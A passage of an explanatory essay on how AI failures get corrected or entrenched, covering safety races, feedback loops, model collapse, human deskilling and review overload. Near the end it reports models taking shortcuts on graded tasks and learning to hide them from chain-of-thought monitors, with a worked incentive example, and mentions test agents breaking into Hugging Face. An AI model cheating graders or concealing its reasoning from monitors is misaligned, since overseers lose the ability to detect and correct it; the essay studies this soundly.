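Even strong attachment to a model may not last. User protests brought GPT-4o back within a day in August 2025, but OpenAI retired it six months later, when only 0.1% of users still chose it.

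That 0.1% may still be a lot of people, since ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users in April 2025, and 0.1% of that is half a million. Even so, the episode shows that a developer can overcome attachment if it gives people time and an alternative. It doesn't show that competition will make a developer do this, because a company that takes away something its customers love may lose them to a rival.

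### When outsiders bear the harm

The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 belonged to OpenAI, which was testing them for its own purposes, so Hugging Face could not have avoided the attack by choosing a different AI supplier. When a harm falls on outsiders, customers have little reason to leave, and a company that spends time preventing it may fall behind competitors that don't.

A simple game shows how competition can push every company towards less caution. Suppose two AI developers, A and B, each decide whether to test their models carefully or cut corners to release them sooner. The numbers are invented profits.

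| | B is careful | B cuts corners |
|---|---|---|
| **A is careful** | A gets 6, B gets 6 | A gets 2, B gets 8 |
| **A cuts corners** | A gets 8, B gets 2 | A gets 4, B gets 4 |

If company B is careful, company A earns 8 by cutting corners and 6 by being careful. If B cuts corners, A earns 4 by doing the same and 2 by being careful. A therefore earns more by cutting corners whatever B does, and B faces the same choice. Both companies end up earning 4, although each would have earned 6 if both had been careful. Economists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) applies the term to the AI industry, where any company or country that slows down alone risks defeat.

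The table leaves out everyone except the two companies. Whether an accident costs the public 20 or 2,000, each company's best choice stays the same as long as neither company pays for it.

A penalty can change the outcome. If a regulator fines a company 3 for cutting corners, A earns 5 by cutting corners against a careful rival and 6 by being careful. Against a careless rival, it earns 1 by cutting corners and 2 by being careful. Any fine above 2 makes being careful the better choice if the regulator catches every offender. If it catches only half of them, the fine has to be above 4, so a regulator that can see inside the companies can use smaller fines.

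Real developers meet the same rivals year after year, so they can reward cooperation and punish cheating. They also suffer some of the harm from their own accidents, as OpenAI did when it paused training after the break-in. Both facts weaken the temptation to cut corners, but they remove it only if the developer expects to lose more from an accident than it gains from speed.

### Can rivalry make AI safer?

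Competition could also have the same effect as the fine. Suppose customers and staff who care about safety leave a careless company for a careful one, moving 3 in profit from the first to the second. A company now earns more by being careful than by cutting corners, whether its rival is careful (6 rather than 5) or careless (5 rather than 4).

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, believes that competition already encourages responsible practices among AI companies. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) calls this a "Race to the Top". He asks people who join Anthropic because of a responsible practice to give that reason to the companies they turned down. He reports that once a few have done so, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. Rivals can also copy safety methods that a company publishes.

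The account is plausible, but it comes from someone whose company benefits from it, and the essay gives no figures. The mechanism also works only if people can see which company is more careful. Job candidates can compare published policies, but they could not have known in June 2026 that OpenAI's staff had let a test continue after a security alert. Competition should therefore improve visible safety practices more than hidden ones. Amodei also concedes that although a leading company has more power to raise other companies' standards, its lead makes the whole field move faster.

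### Calls for an outside brake

In July 2026, 1,224 employees of AI companies signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*. According to the full text in the blogger thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, it described companies and countries as under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" the development of AI. The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools that a slowdown would require, but they did not ask for an immediate slowdown. Building the tools early would keep that option open, since governments that wait until they need them may not have time to make them.

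OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter, and OpenAI's chief scientist and Amodei signed it. By one count based on LinkedIn's staff numbers, 9.8% of Anthropic's employees had signed by July 28, compared with 3.3% at OpenAI and 1.9% at Google and its AI laboratory DeepMind. The letter thus had strong support among senior researchers, but most employees did not sign it.

The companies could try to agree on a slower pace among themselves, but agreements between competitors may break antitrust law. Amodei (2026) argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published that September, that some useful kinds of coordination would need government support for this reason. A week earlier, in a letter published by the New York State Assembly (2026), the lawmakers behind three state AI safety laws had urged the companies to work together on pacing.

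In his September essay, Amodei proposed that every leading developer give independent evaluators the kind of access its own employees have. This would address hidden practices, and Anthropic committed to it without waiting for others. Amodei also argued that an extra year or two before AI reaches critical levels of capability would let researchers make it much safer. Berkowitz (2026) reports in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that the four biggest AI companies had endorsed a slower pace within nine hours. Later that month they signed a voluntary accord at the White House.

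On November 30, Amodei's second essay outlined a law that would require risk assessments, outside testing and resident evaluators, and would let the government block dangerous training or releases. Developers would also have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to help build the next one. AI now does much of the work of improving AI, so a flaw in one model could affect its successors before anyone finds it. In the earlier model of growth and correction, the wait slows growth so that correction can keep up.

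Parekh (2026) notes in *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'* that Anthropic also adopted its own waiting period, but of only 14 days. The company separately delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks. The gap between 14 days and 60 to 90 days is about what we would expect from the game, because a company can exercise some caution alone but will accept much more if its rivals have to do the same.

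*Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reports that the United States had passed no new law on the subject eleven weeks after the September essay. A purely American law would not bind developers in China, which is partly why Amodei opposes a general pause. Both essays support seeking an agreement with China.

### The charge of regulatory capture

David Sacks, who co-chairs President Trump's science and technology council, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", meaning that established companies use regulation to protect themselves from competitors. He argued that its "fixed costs that big labs can absorb" would not work for the many small models that businesses customise for their own use. A $10 million audit would take 0.1% of the revenue of a company that earns $10 billion, and all the revenue of one that earns $10 million.

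Amodei's motives deserve some suspicion too. Karpf (2026) agrees in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that commercial incentives can produce a race to the bottom, but points out that Anthropic is winning the race it wants to slow. A leader may gain from any rule that makes it harder for rivals to catch up.

The charge is stronger against some parts of the plan than others. Audits and resident evaluators have large fixed costs, and the biggest companies already have the lawyers and security staff to deal with them. The waiting period mainly restrains companies that use their most advanced models to build better ones, so a start-up that adapts an existing model for accountants would lose nothing by it. Lawmakers could meet much of Sacks's objection by applying the expensive requirements only to developers of the most capable models, as Amodei's proposal for "frontier" legislation implies. They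 would still have to decide how to handle smaller models that anyone can download and strip of their safeguards, since some of those models could also be dangerous.

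## What happens when an AI system's outputs shape its future data?

Developers often retrain AI systems on recent data, which can correct an error without pressure from customers or regulators. Retraining is less reliable when the system has influenced the data. If a bank charges higher interest to borrowers whom its model considers risky, more of them will default, and the next version of the model will learn from those defaults. Repeated retraining can shrink or enlarge an error, depending on how strong the feedback is.

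A simple rule shows the difference:

next error = 10 + k × current error

Each round of training adds 10 units of new error, and a fraction k of the current error carries over into the next version.

| Round | k = 0.5 | k = 1 | k = 1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 2 | 15 | 20 | 21 |
| 3 | 17.5 | 30 | 33.1 |
| 10 | 20.0 | 100 | 159.4 |

If k is below 1, the error doesn't disappear but settles at 10 ÷ (1 − k). That is 20, twice its starting size, when k is 0.5, and 100 when k is 0.9. If k is 1 or more, the error keeps growing. As in the earlier model of growth and correction, a small change near the threshold can determine whether the error levels off or keeps growing.

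Most of what researchers know about these loops comes from mathematics, simulations and laboratory training runs, not from deployed systems.

### Performative prediction

A prediction is *performative* if it changes the outcome it is about. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, worked out when retraining can cope with this. They write θ (theta) for the model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, and D(θ) for the population of people and outcomes that results once the model is in use. The loss is a penalty for wrong predictions. Retraining chooses

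next θ = the θ with the lowest average loss on D(current θ)

Whether this process settles down depends on three quantities:

- ε (epsilon) is the sensitivity, or how far the population can shift when θ changes by one unit.
- β (beta) limits how much a shift in the data can change the slope of the loss, which training follows to find the best θ.
- γ (gamma) measures how sharply the loss curves upwards around its lowest point. The sharper the curve, the less the best θ moves when the data shift.

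Suppose two versions of a model are one unit apart. The populations they produce differ by at most ε, which changes the slope of the loss by at most εβ. The curvature then limits the distance between the two retrained models to εβ/γ. This ratio corresponds to k. If it is below 1 (ε < γ/β), each round of retraining brings the model closer to a single stable point.

With β = 2 and γ = 1, for example, the guarantee requires ε to be below 0.5. At ε = 0.25, each retraining at least halves the remaining distance to the stable point. At ε = 0.6, the ratio is 1.2 and the guarantee no longer holds. Retraining may still converge, but Perdomo and colleagues constructed cases in which it never does. In one, the outcome is 0 whenever the model predicts at least ½ and 1 whenever it predicts less, so with retraining the predictions alternate between 1 and 0 forever. A traffic app could behave similarly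 if it sent every driver to the road that was empty yesterday.

The guarantee also requires a smooth, bowl-shaped loss. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey of the field, confirms that the guarantee fails if any of these conditions isn't met. Large neural networks don't have bowl-shaped losses, so the theorem doesn't cover them. Perdomo and colleagues tested the theorem on a simple credit-scoring model, using real financial records but simulating how applicants would respond.

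### Why a stable model can be a bad one

At a stable point, retraining produces the same model. This can look like success even when the model has done harm, as in the following example, adapted from Perdomo and colleagues with invented numbers. If a bank treated everyone alike, 60% of borrowers in group A and 40% in group B would repay their loans. But the bank gives better terms to people it expects to repay. A group's actual repayment rate rises by 0.3 percentage points for each point the bank's forecast is above 50%, and falls by the same amount for each point below.

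The bank starts with a forecast of 60% for group A, and 63% repay. It retrains its model and forecasts 63%, and 63.9% repay. The forecasts settle at 64.3% for group A and 35.7% for group B. These forecasts are exactly right, and new data will keep confirming them. Yet the gap between the groups has grown from 20 points to almost 29, entirely because of the bank's terms.

Reducing the bank's prediction error further would make matters worse for group B. The forecasts with the lowest average squared error are 75% and 25%, which widen the actual gap to 35 points. These forecasts are too extreme to be accurate, but they make borrowers' behaviour easier to predict, which lowers the error more than the inaccuracy raises it.

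Retraining can also fail by the developer's own measure. Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic (2021), in *Outside the Echo Chamber*, constructed a case in which the stable model has the highest loss of any available. In their example, β = γ = 1 and ε = 0.75, so retraining is sure to converge. Each retraining appears to lower the loss on the existing data, but the population shifts once the new model is in use, and the loss rises. The initial model has a loss of −4 (lower is better). The first retraining appears to improve this to −4.5, but the loss after deployment is −2.25. It is −1.27 after the next round and ends at 0, the worst possible value.

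Khorsandi, Gupta and Mofakhami (2024) proved in *Tight Lower Bounds and Improved Convergence in Performative Prediction* that retraining settles faster, and in more situations, when it uses data from earlier rounds as well as the latest. This helps with instability, but not when the point where the system settles is a bad one. Retraining more often may not help either. *Collective dynamics of strategic classification* (2025) presents a mathematical model of people adapting to systems that approve loans or choose job candidates. In that model, faster retraining can lead to a state in which unqualified applicants succeed by gaming the system.

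### The predictive policing loop

Predictive policing systems use past crime records to decide where to send officers. Officers mostly discover crime where the system has sent them, so the system partly creates its own records. *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) analysed this with an urn model that represents the records as coloured balls in a jar.

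One officer covers two districts. An urn holds red balls for district A and black balls for district B. Each day the system draws a ball at random, puts it back and sends the officer to the matching district. If the officer finds a crime there, the system adds another ball of that colour.

Suppose the officer has a 10% chance of finding a crime on a visit to A and an 11% chance on a visit to B. District B then has 52.4% of the crime and should get 52.4% of the patrols. If the urn starts out half black, 52.4% of the new balls will be black on average. But as black balls accumulate, the officer visits B more often. Once the urn is 60% black, about 62% of new balls are black, and at 90% black, about 91% are. The share of black is always higher among the new balls than in the urn, so in the long run every patrol goes to B.

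If the two districts have equal crime rates, the patrols settle into a random split that depends on the starting balls and on luck in the early draws. If there is one ball of each colour at the start, every split is equally likely.

The runaway can be very slow, though. If the crime rates are 10% and 11% and the urn starts with one ball of each colour, a rough calculation that ignores chance puts B's share of patrols at 91% only after about 100 billion recorded crimes. Early luck would matter far more in a real city. The runaway is faster if crime rates differ more or if the system discards old records. Ensign and colleagues simulated two districts of Oakland, California, using estimates of drug use, and removed about 1% of the balls each day. The busier district should have received 56.7% of patrols, but its share converged to 100% over 1,000 simulated days.

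Residents also report crimes, whichever district the officer is in, and these reports weaken the loop but don't remove it. If reports and officers' discoveries count equally in the 10% and 11% example, B ends up with 53.6% of patrols, which is close to the correct share. But this result assumes that residents of both districts report crime at its true rate, and there is considerable evidence that reporting varies from area to area.

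Correcting for how often police patrolled each district can repair the loop. Suppose districts A and B both have a 10% crime rate, but 900 of 1,000 patrols went to A and the rest to B. Officers will record about 90 crimes in A and 10 in B. Dividing each count by the district's share of patrols gives 90 ÷ 0.9 = 100 and 10 ÷ 0.1 = 100, correctly showing equal crime. Ensign and colleagues got the same effect by randomly discarding 90% of the records from A and 10% of those from B, which leaves about 9 from each.

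"Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing" tested a repair that gives less weight to crimes found in districts police visit more often. The test used a version of PredPol, a system then used by police in Los Angeles, with Oakland's crime records and simulated patrols. Without the repair, the split between the two districts varied widely from one run to the next. With it, the split fluctuated around the correct value. Nobody tested the repair on real patrols, and it may not work if officers discover crime more easily in one district than in the other. It also requires officers to keep visiting both districts, since reweighting can't recover crimes from a place where nobody looked.

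### Model collapse

Language models learn largely from text on the web, which now includes a great deal of AI-written text. *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2024) describes *model collapse*, in which successive models trained on earlier models' output gradually match the original data less and less. Rare material disappears first. If something makes up one in 1,000 examples, a random sample of 1,000 has a 37% chance of missing it. If each model is trained only on the previous model's output, then once one model stops producing the rare material, later models can't learn it.

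In their main experiment, Shumailov and colleagues trained a small language model on Wikipedia articles, then trained each later version on text generated by the previous version. Perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts real text, rose from 20 to 28 when they kept none of the original articles in the training data. When they kept 10% of the articles, the models got only slightly worse.

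In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) compared what happens when each round's new synthetic data replaces the old data and when it is added to the old data. They proved the following result for a simple linear model, with the first round's error set to 1.

| Round | Error if synthetic data replace old data | Error if all data accumulate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
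| 2 | 2 | 1.25 |
| 10 | 10 | 1.55 |
| 100 | 100 | 1.63 |

Replacing the data corresponds to k = 1 in the opening example, because each round passes on all of the old error and adds the same amount again. When data accumulate, each new batch is a smaller part of the total. The tenth batch is a tenth of the data and adds a hundredth as much error as the first. The total error never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.64, times the first batch's error.

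Experiments with small models mostly agreed. Language models trained on growing sets of children's stories did not get worse, although GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had written even the original stories. Image models slowly got worse, and the faces they generated lost details such as glasses.

The debate has since moved from whether collapse is inevitable to how much human data is enough and what is lost even then. *Position* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) found eight definitions of model collapse in 28 papers. In one case, an image generator's error doubled by the fifth round and then levelled off. One team called this collapse, and another cited the same graph as evidence against collapse. *Position* concludes that the catastrophic predictions mostly rely on unrealistic assumptions, such as developers deleting all their earlier data, but that the loss of rare material is a real threat. Schaeffer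 also worked on the 2024 study of accumulating data, so *Position* is not an independent assessment of that study.

Synthetic data can be useful. Kang, Ardalani and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training*, trained more than 1,000 language models, mostly at Meta. With large amounts of data, a mixture of one-third web text rephrased by AI and two-thirds ordinary web text reached the same accuracy 5 to 10 times faster than web text alone. But a mixture with two-thirds textbook-style passages, written from scratch by AI, did worse than web text alone, in line with predictions of model collapse. These models went through only one round of training on synthetic data, so the study can't show which effects build up over many rounds.

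Nobody has established the minimum amount of human data needed over many rounds of training. In *Preventing Model Collapse*, Marchi, Silvestre and colleagues (2026) argue that earlier theory set it too low, because its way of measuring error makes very different models look similar when there are many possible outputs. In one of their examples, ten times as many possible outputs would require more than 300 times as much human data per synthetic example, whereas the earlier theory implied ten times as much. Their theorem gives an amount that guarantees stability, but it doesn't prove that a model trained on less will collapse.

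The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) says that keeping human data in the training mixture is now the standard precaution. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) warns that quality drops each round without it. General collapse looks like a failure that developers will correct, because they suffer from it themselves, can detect it by testing models on human text, and have a remedy.

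The loss of rare material is less likely to correct itself, because a model's average score can stay high while it gets worse at an uncommon language. *When Sample Selection Bias Precipitates Model Collapse* (2026) discusses an argument that marginalised communities and speakers of languages with little available text may be affected earlier and more severely. These groups are also likely to be a small share of a developer's customers.

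Later training may not fully undo the damage. In *Nepotistically Trained Generative Image Models Collapse*, Bohacek and Farid found that image models produced badly distorted images after retraining on even small amounts of their own output, and did not completely recover when retrained on real images alone. A developer that has kept an earlier version of a model can go back to it, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o, but nobody can return the web to an earlier state.

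### Do chatbots narrow what people believe?

People's beliefs can become part of a similar loop. A chatbot learns opinions from its users and repeats them to other users, who may treat them as independent confirmation. In *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, Qiu, He and colleagues (2025) suggest that this could make a population increasingly confident in a false belief. They examined the idea with a mathematical model, a simulation and records of real chatbot use.

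In the mathematical model, people try to estimate an unknown number from their own noisy observations and from an AI's answers. The AI gives each person's belief a weight of λ₁ (lambda) relative to its own, and each person gives the AI's belief a weight of λ₂. The group is certain to settle on a wrong answer if

number of people × λ₁ × λ₂ > 1

With 100 people, weights just above 0.1 are enough to cross the threshold. Each person's opinion comes back through the AI as if it were new evidence, and above the threshold this double counting grows faster than real observations can correct it.

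The result depends heavily on how trust changes with the size of the group. If an AI that serves 100 people gives each of them a weight of only 1/100, the formula reduces to λ₂ > 1, and the group goes wrong only if people trust the AI more than themselves. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that people tend to trust each member of a larger group less. The model also leaves out fact-checking and anything the AI learns independently of its users.

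In the simulation, 100 copies of a small language model played people with differing views on four topics from an online debating forum. Another copy summarised everyone's views and presented itself as an authority. The group converged on an extreme position on all four topics. This shows that the loop can work in ordinary language, but the 100 copies had been told how much to trust the authority and received no new outside evidence.

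The real-world data are more mixed. Qiu and colleagues analysed 837,989 conversations that 167,062 people had with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 over a year. They measured how varied the ideas in users' messages were, concentrating on morality, politics and religion. Variety on these subjects fell in messages to GPT-4 but rose in messages to GPT-3.5. On the main measure, the trend turned downwards after all three of the model updates they could study, as the hypothesis predicts. Other measures were less consistent for one of the updates. Among the most active users, all six measures pointed to a loss of variety after updates, but only two results were statistically significant.

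Qiu and colleagues call this evidence preliminary and say they don't know why the drops occurred. What people type into a chatbot is also a poor guide to what they believe, since they may just start using it for a narrower range of tasks. The study gives good reason to run experiments in which some users get a chatbot that has learned from recent users and others get one that hasn't, but it isn't evidence that anyone's beliefs have locked in.

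### Retraining without exploration

Retraining can go wrong even when an AI system and its users want the same thing. *Failure Modes in AI Retraining Dynamics* (Banihashem, Collina and colleagues, ICML 2026) studies a mathematical model of this situation. In the model, users adapt to what the AI does well, and their prompts only partly reveal what they want. The developer retrains "greedily", using whatever seems best on the current data and never trying alternatives just to learn about them.

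The system can then get stuck at an outcome worse than the best one available. For example, a design tool might draw good bar charts but mediocre maps. People who want maps get disappointing results and start asking for bar charts instead. The next version has few maps to learn from, so it doesn't improve at them, even if a little more training on them would have made it excellent. Banihashem and colleagues prove that in every version of the problem they consider, the system has some chance of getting stuck, although that chance may be small.

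In some versions, the system can also become worse than when it started. The design tool might lose its modest skill at maps, and its users would never complain because they have stopped asking for maps. Neither result is an estimate of how often deployed systems fail this way.

The developer could reduce the risk by occasionally offering a map to someone who asked for a chart, much as a police force could keep sending some patrols to the quieter district. But the developer expects the map to be a worse answer, so a company that judges each update by immediate user satisfaction has little reason to offer one.

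## How do people lose the ability to check AI systems?

If a design tool gets worse at drawing maps, a professional mapmaker can still spot the fault. But if nobody has that skill any more, or nobody has time to look, the fault stays. Every correction depends on someone having the skill and time to check, so losing either makes all of a system's failures harder to correct.

The earlier model of growth and correction shows how losing the ability to check AI lets failures grow. Suppose a company has three kinds of AI failure, each of which would grow by 10% a month if uncorrected. Its staff correct them at rates of 12%, 15% and 20%, so all three are shrinking. Then the staff lose a third of their capacity to correct failures, and the rates fall to 8%, 10% and about 13%. The first failure starts to grow, the second stops shrinking and the third shrinks more slowly, although the AI hasn't changed.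 The loss is also easy to miss, because people who check less find fewer errors, which can look like an improvement.

Sometimes a rule weakens checking, as when English courts presumed that computers like Horizon were working. More often, checking weakens without anyone deciding it should, because people get out of practice, receive more work than they can read, or lose the evidence that used to reveal errors. This can happen even where people still have the political and economic influence to act on what they find.

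### Skills that fade without use

The best-known evidence of fading skill comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI can mark suspected growths on the screen. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied how 19 doctors at four Polish centres performed without AI in the three months before it was introduced and in the three months after, when they used it regularly. According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of research on AI and clinical reasoning, the doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of unaided colonoscopies before (226 of 795) and 22.4% after (145 of 648).

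Each doctor had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies, according to The Hospitalist, so inexperience doesn't explain the drop. The researchers think constant exposure to AI can make doctors less motivated and less focused, Scientific American reports.

The study was observational, so other factors could explain the drop. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted by Science Media Centre Spain (2025), points out that the number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382 after AI arrived, so busier doctors may have missed more. Only 648 of those 1,382 were unaided, and the patients in that group may have differed from earlier ones. *Augmentation or erosion?* adds seasonal variation and longer trends as possible explanations. The drop was larger at centres that started with higher detection rates, which surprised the researchers. Chance could explain part of that, because a centre that has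 an unusually good three months will usually do worse in the next three, with or without AI.

A Norwegian trial published in June 2026 followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies to test what happens after AI is taken away (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*). The table gives the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor found at least one polyp of 5 millimetres or more.

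| | Before AI | With AI | After AI was removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less experienced doctors (7) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced doctors (6) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

After adjustment for differences between patients, neither group's unaided performance had changed significantly. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the Polish loss may be temporary. The Polish doctors were still using AI for other patients when the researchers measured their unaided work, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it.

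That is plausible, but the Norwegian trial can't rule out a lasting loss. Its experienced doctors found no more polyps with AI than without it, so they may never have relied on it. Their results are also compatible with a moderate decline. The odds ratio, which compares the odds of finding a polyp after using AI with the odds before, had a 95% confidence interval of 0.76 to 1.12. The bottom of that range corresponds to a fall in the detection rate from 28.3% to about 23%. The Polish estimate was 0.69, with an interval of 0.53 to 0.89, so the two ranges overlap. The less experienced doctors had on average 17 more months of practice by the final phase, which could have hidden a loss. Three of them performed 25 or fewer colonoscopies in that phase.

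Pedersen and colleagues also discuss a three-year study by Okumura and colleagues, in which doctors' unaided detection held steady after they began using AI. The doctors may have improved for other reasons, but the result still counts against the idea that routine AI use always erodes skill. Neither the Polish nor the Norwegian study measured how much practice a doctor needs to recover a skill that has faded.

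People who start out with AI may never learn the skill. Bastani and colleagues (2025), in *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning*, ran a randomised experiment with nearly a thousand students at a Turkish high school. Some practised mathematics with an ordinary chatbot based on GPT-4, some with a tutoring version, and some with only their notes and textbooks. Students with the ordinary chatbot solved 48% more of the practice problems than those without AI, but then scored 17% lower on an exam taken without AI.

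The tutoring version gave hints written with teachers' help and had instructions not to reveal answers. Its users did 127% better than students without AI in practice, and about as well in the exam. The safeguards largely prevented the harm, but the improvement in practice produced no measurable gain in learning. Students with the ordinary chatbot did not think they had learned less, which suggests people can't be relied on to notice this kind of loss.

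Because the experiment was randomised, it shows more clearly than the Polish study that AI caused the difference. But the exams came soon after the practice and covered only a few lessons, so we can't tell much from them about whether students would catch up later.

### More work than people can review

Skilled people can also lose oversight when AI produces work faster than they can read it. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) covers 802 developers at a software company whose chief technology officer set a goal in June 2025 of doubling output with AI. The data include 196,212 pull requests, which are proposed changes to a program's code. By April 2026 the average active developer was proposing 2.09 times as many changes as in early 2025.

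The company's total output of changes grew 3.1-fold, while the number of people reviewing them grew only 1.5-fold. The share of changes that any human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share that a human reviewer commented on fell from 39% to 21%. The share that received automated review rose from about 19% to 84%. The next table combines these figures, scaled so that the company's earlier output equals 100 changes.

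| | Before | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| A person reviewed it and wrote a comment | 39 | 65 |
| A person approved it without a comment | 50 | 146 |
| No person reviewed it | 11 | 99 |
| **All changes** | **100** | **310** |

People were commenting on more changes than before, but output grew faster than they could review it, and the number of changes that no person reviewed rose about ninefold.

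Yet the share of changes that developers later reverted, or undid, did not rise. This could mean that the remaining review was adequate, and that much of the earlier human review had added little. But someone has to notice a fault before reverting it:

share reverted = share with a serious fault × share of those faults that someone notices and reverts

A steady revert rate doesn't show that the fault rate is steady if checking has also changed. In a hypothetical case where 4% of changes have a serious fault and developers catch and revert half of those, they revert 2% of all changes. If the fault rate doubles to 8% but developers catch only a quarter of the faulty changes, they still revert 2%.

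Other evidence from the company is mixed. In the two weeks after an AI-written change, its author was no more likely to propose a bug fix than a new feature in the same part of the codebase. AI-written changes also got slightly more human comments than other changes of the same size. But He and colleagues estimate that bug fixes per developer grew 2.6-fold while all changes grew 1.8-fold, and they can't tell whether the extra fixes repaired old faults or new ones. They conclude that quality did not drop suddenly, but that their measures miss defects, outages and hard-to-maintain code. That seems right, because a disaster would probably have shown up in these data, but a slow build-up of faults might not have.

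A company could check code changes that nobody has read by having experienced engineers fully review a random sample of them. Code review also teaches reviewers how a program works. If they read less code, fewer people will be able to diagnose a fault that appears years later.

### Deciding what to skip

Reviewers who can't read everything decide what to skip based on how reliable they think the AI is. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) tested the effect of misjudging that reliability. Reviewers checked drafts in which the true error rate was 30%. When told the true rate, all 40 looked something up. When told that the rate was 3%, 29 of 40 looked up nothing, and a wrong figure reached the client in 22.5% of cases instead of none. Reviewers given the false rate spent 21 fewer minutes checking each draft, but the errors they missed added an average of 135 minutes of later work per draft, since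 the experiment counted each missed error as 600 minutes of work.

The reviewers could still catch wrong figures. Those who looked up a line that exposed the wrong figure always corrected it, and all 16 errors that got through came from reviews that never looked up such a line. However, the experiment set these costs in a prompt, so the reviewers were probably language models standing in for people. The result illustrates a mechanism but does not estimate how much human reviewers would miss.

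*Counting the Bandages* recommends a minimum amount of evidence before anyone declares that a task needs no review. If q is the highest acceptable error rate, reviewers should audit about 3 ÷ q pieces of work and find no errors. For a limit of 1%, that means 300 clean audits, because if the true rate were 1%, the chance of 300 clean results in a row would be

0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05

When errors are dangerous, the limit on the error rate has to be low, and the rule then requires many audits. A limit of 0.1% takes about 3,000, and a new version of the model could make them out of date. Testing reviewers with planted errors takes less work, but those errors can be easier to catch than real ones, which makes the reviewers look better than they are.

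### Corrections that hide the evidence

A correction can also damage the evidence that monitors rely on, such as a model's written reasoning. In March 2025, OpenAI's *CoT Monitoring* reported that GPT-4o was much better at catching another model's cheating on coding tasks when it could read that model's reasoning than when it saw only actions and outputs. But if developers penalise a model for mentioning a cheat, it may keep cheating and stop mentioning it.

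*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which Google accidentally let a penalty meant to discourage shortcuts reach the model's written reasoning. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), reports that words associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the reasoning over the course of training, while features of the model's solutions that suggest shortcuts became 26% more common. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

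If the 26% rise reflects the true number of shortcuts, 100 shortcuts at the start became 126 at the end:

| | Start of training | End of training |
|---|---|---|
| Shortcuts the model mentioned | 89 | 80 |
| Shortcuts it did not mention | 11 | 46 |
| **All shortcuts** | **100** | **126** |

The problem had grown, and the hidden part had roughly quadrupled, but someone who watched only the words would have thought the problem had shrunk by more than half. The model still mentioned most of its shortcuts, so a careful reader could have caught many of them, although the model used fewer words that signaled them.

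Penalizing a model for mentioning shortcuts in its reasoning can train it to hide them. Suppose a shortcut earns 10 points if the grader misses it, an honest attempt earns 5 on average, and the model loses 6 for mentioning a shortcut. A shortcut it mentions then earns 4, less than an honest attempt, but one it doesn't mention still earns 10. Training pushes the model towards whatever earns most, which here is the hidden shortcut. A better correction would fix the grader so that shortcuts no longer earn more than honest attempts, without penalizing the reasoning.

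Google found this in a small run that was not part of any released model, so the percentages may not apply elsewhere. The cause is still fairly clear, because mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant in a similar run where the penalty was calculated without access to the reasoning.

Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* describes several accidents at Anthropic similar to Google's. Redwood argues that these accidents make it harder to know how well current models behave, because people might miss bad behaviour or take a model's deliberate act for a mistake. The damage could also spread if a developer uses an affected model's reasoning to start training later models. Redwood acknowledges that Anthropic did not rely much on readable reasoning when arguing that its models were safe.

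Developers may not know how far they can trust a model's reasoning even if no accident has occurred. Cheng reports that Gemini 3.1 Pro is unusually good at controlling what it writes in its reasoning. Nobody knew this when Google released the model, because the test that revealed it did not exist yet. Google DeepMind's *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)* (2026) argues for keeping reasoning readable partly because investigators will need it after future warning shots, as they did after the Hugging Face incident.

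### Which lost skills matter?

Losing a skill matters when people need it to catch a tool's errors or to take over when the tool is unavailable. People have given up many other skills without harm. Few engineers can still use a slide rule, for example, but they don't need to, because calculators are reliable and a spare one is cheap.

Even then, the tool may be worth more than the skill. The less experienced Norwegian doctors found polyps in 39.5% of colonoscopies with AI and 31.9% without it. Suppose that using AI lowered their unaided rate by 6 percentage points, as in Poland, to 25.9%. If they used AI for a share p of their patients, their overall detection rate would be

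39.5p + 25.9(1 − p)

This is higher than 31.9 whenever p is above about 0.44. A hospital that used AI for most patients would therefore find more polyps overall, despite the lost skill. The calculation mixes two countries and two measures of detection, so it is only an illustration. The gain also wouldn't extend to experienced doctors. AI brought them no measurable benefit in Norway, so nothing would offset any loss of skill.

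Someone using a calculator can notice an absurd answer without being able to do the sum by hand, but many AI outputs lack such an easy check. Spotting a false quotation in a legal brief or a subtle flaw in a program takes much of the skill needed to write the brief or program, so people who stop doing such work may also lose the ability to judge it.

### Can AI do the checking?

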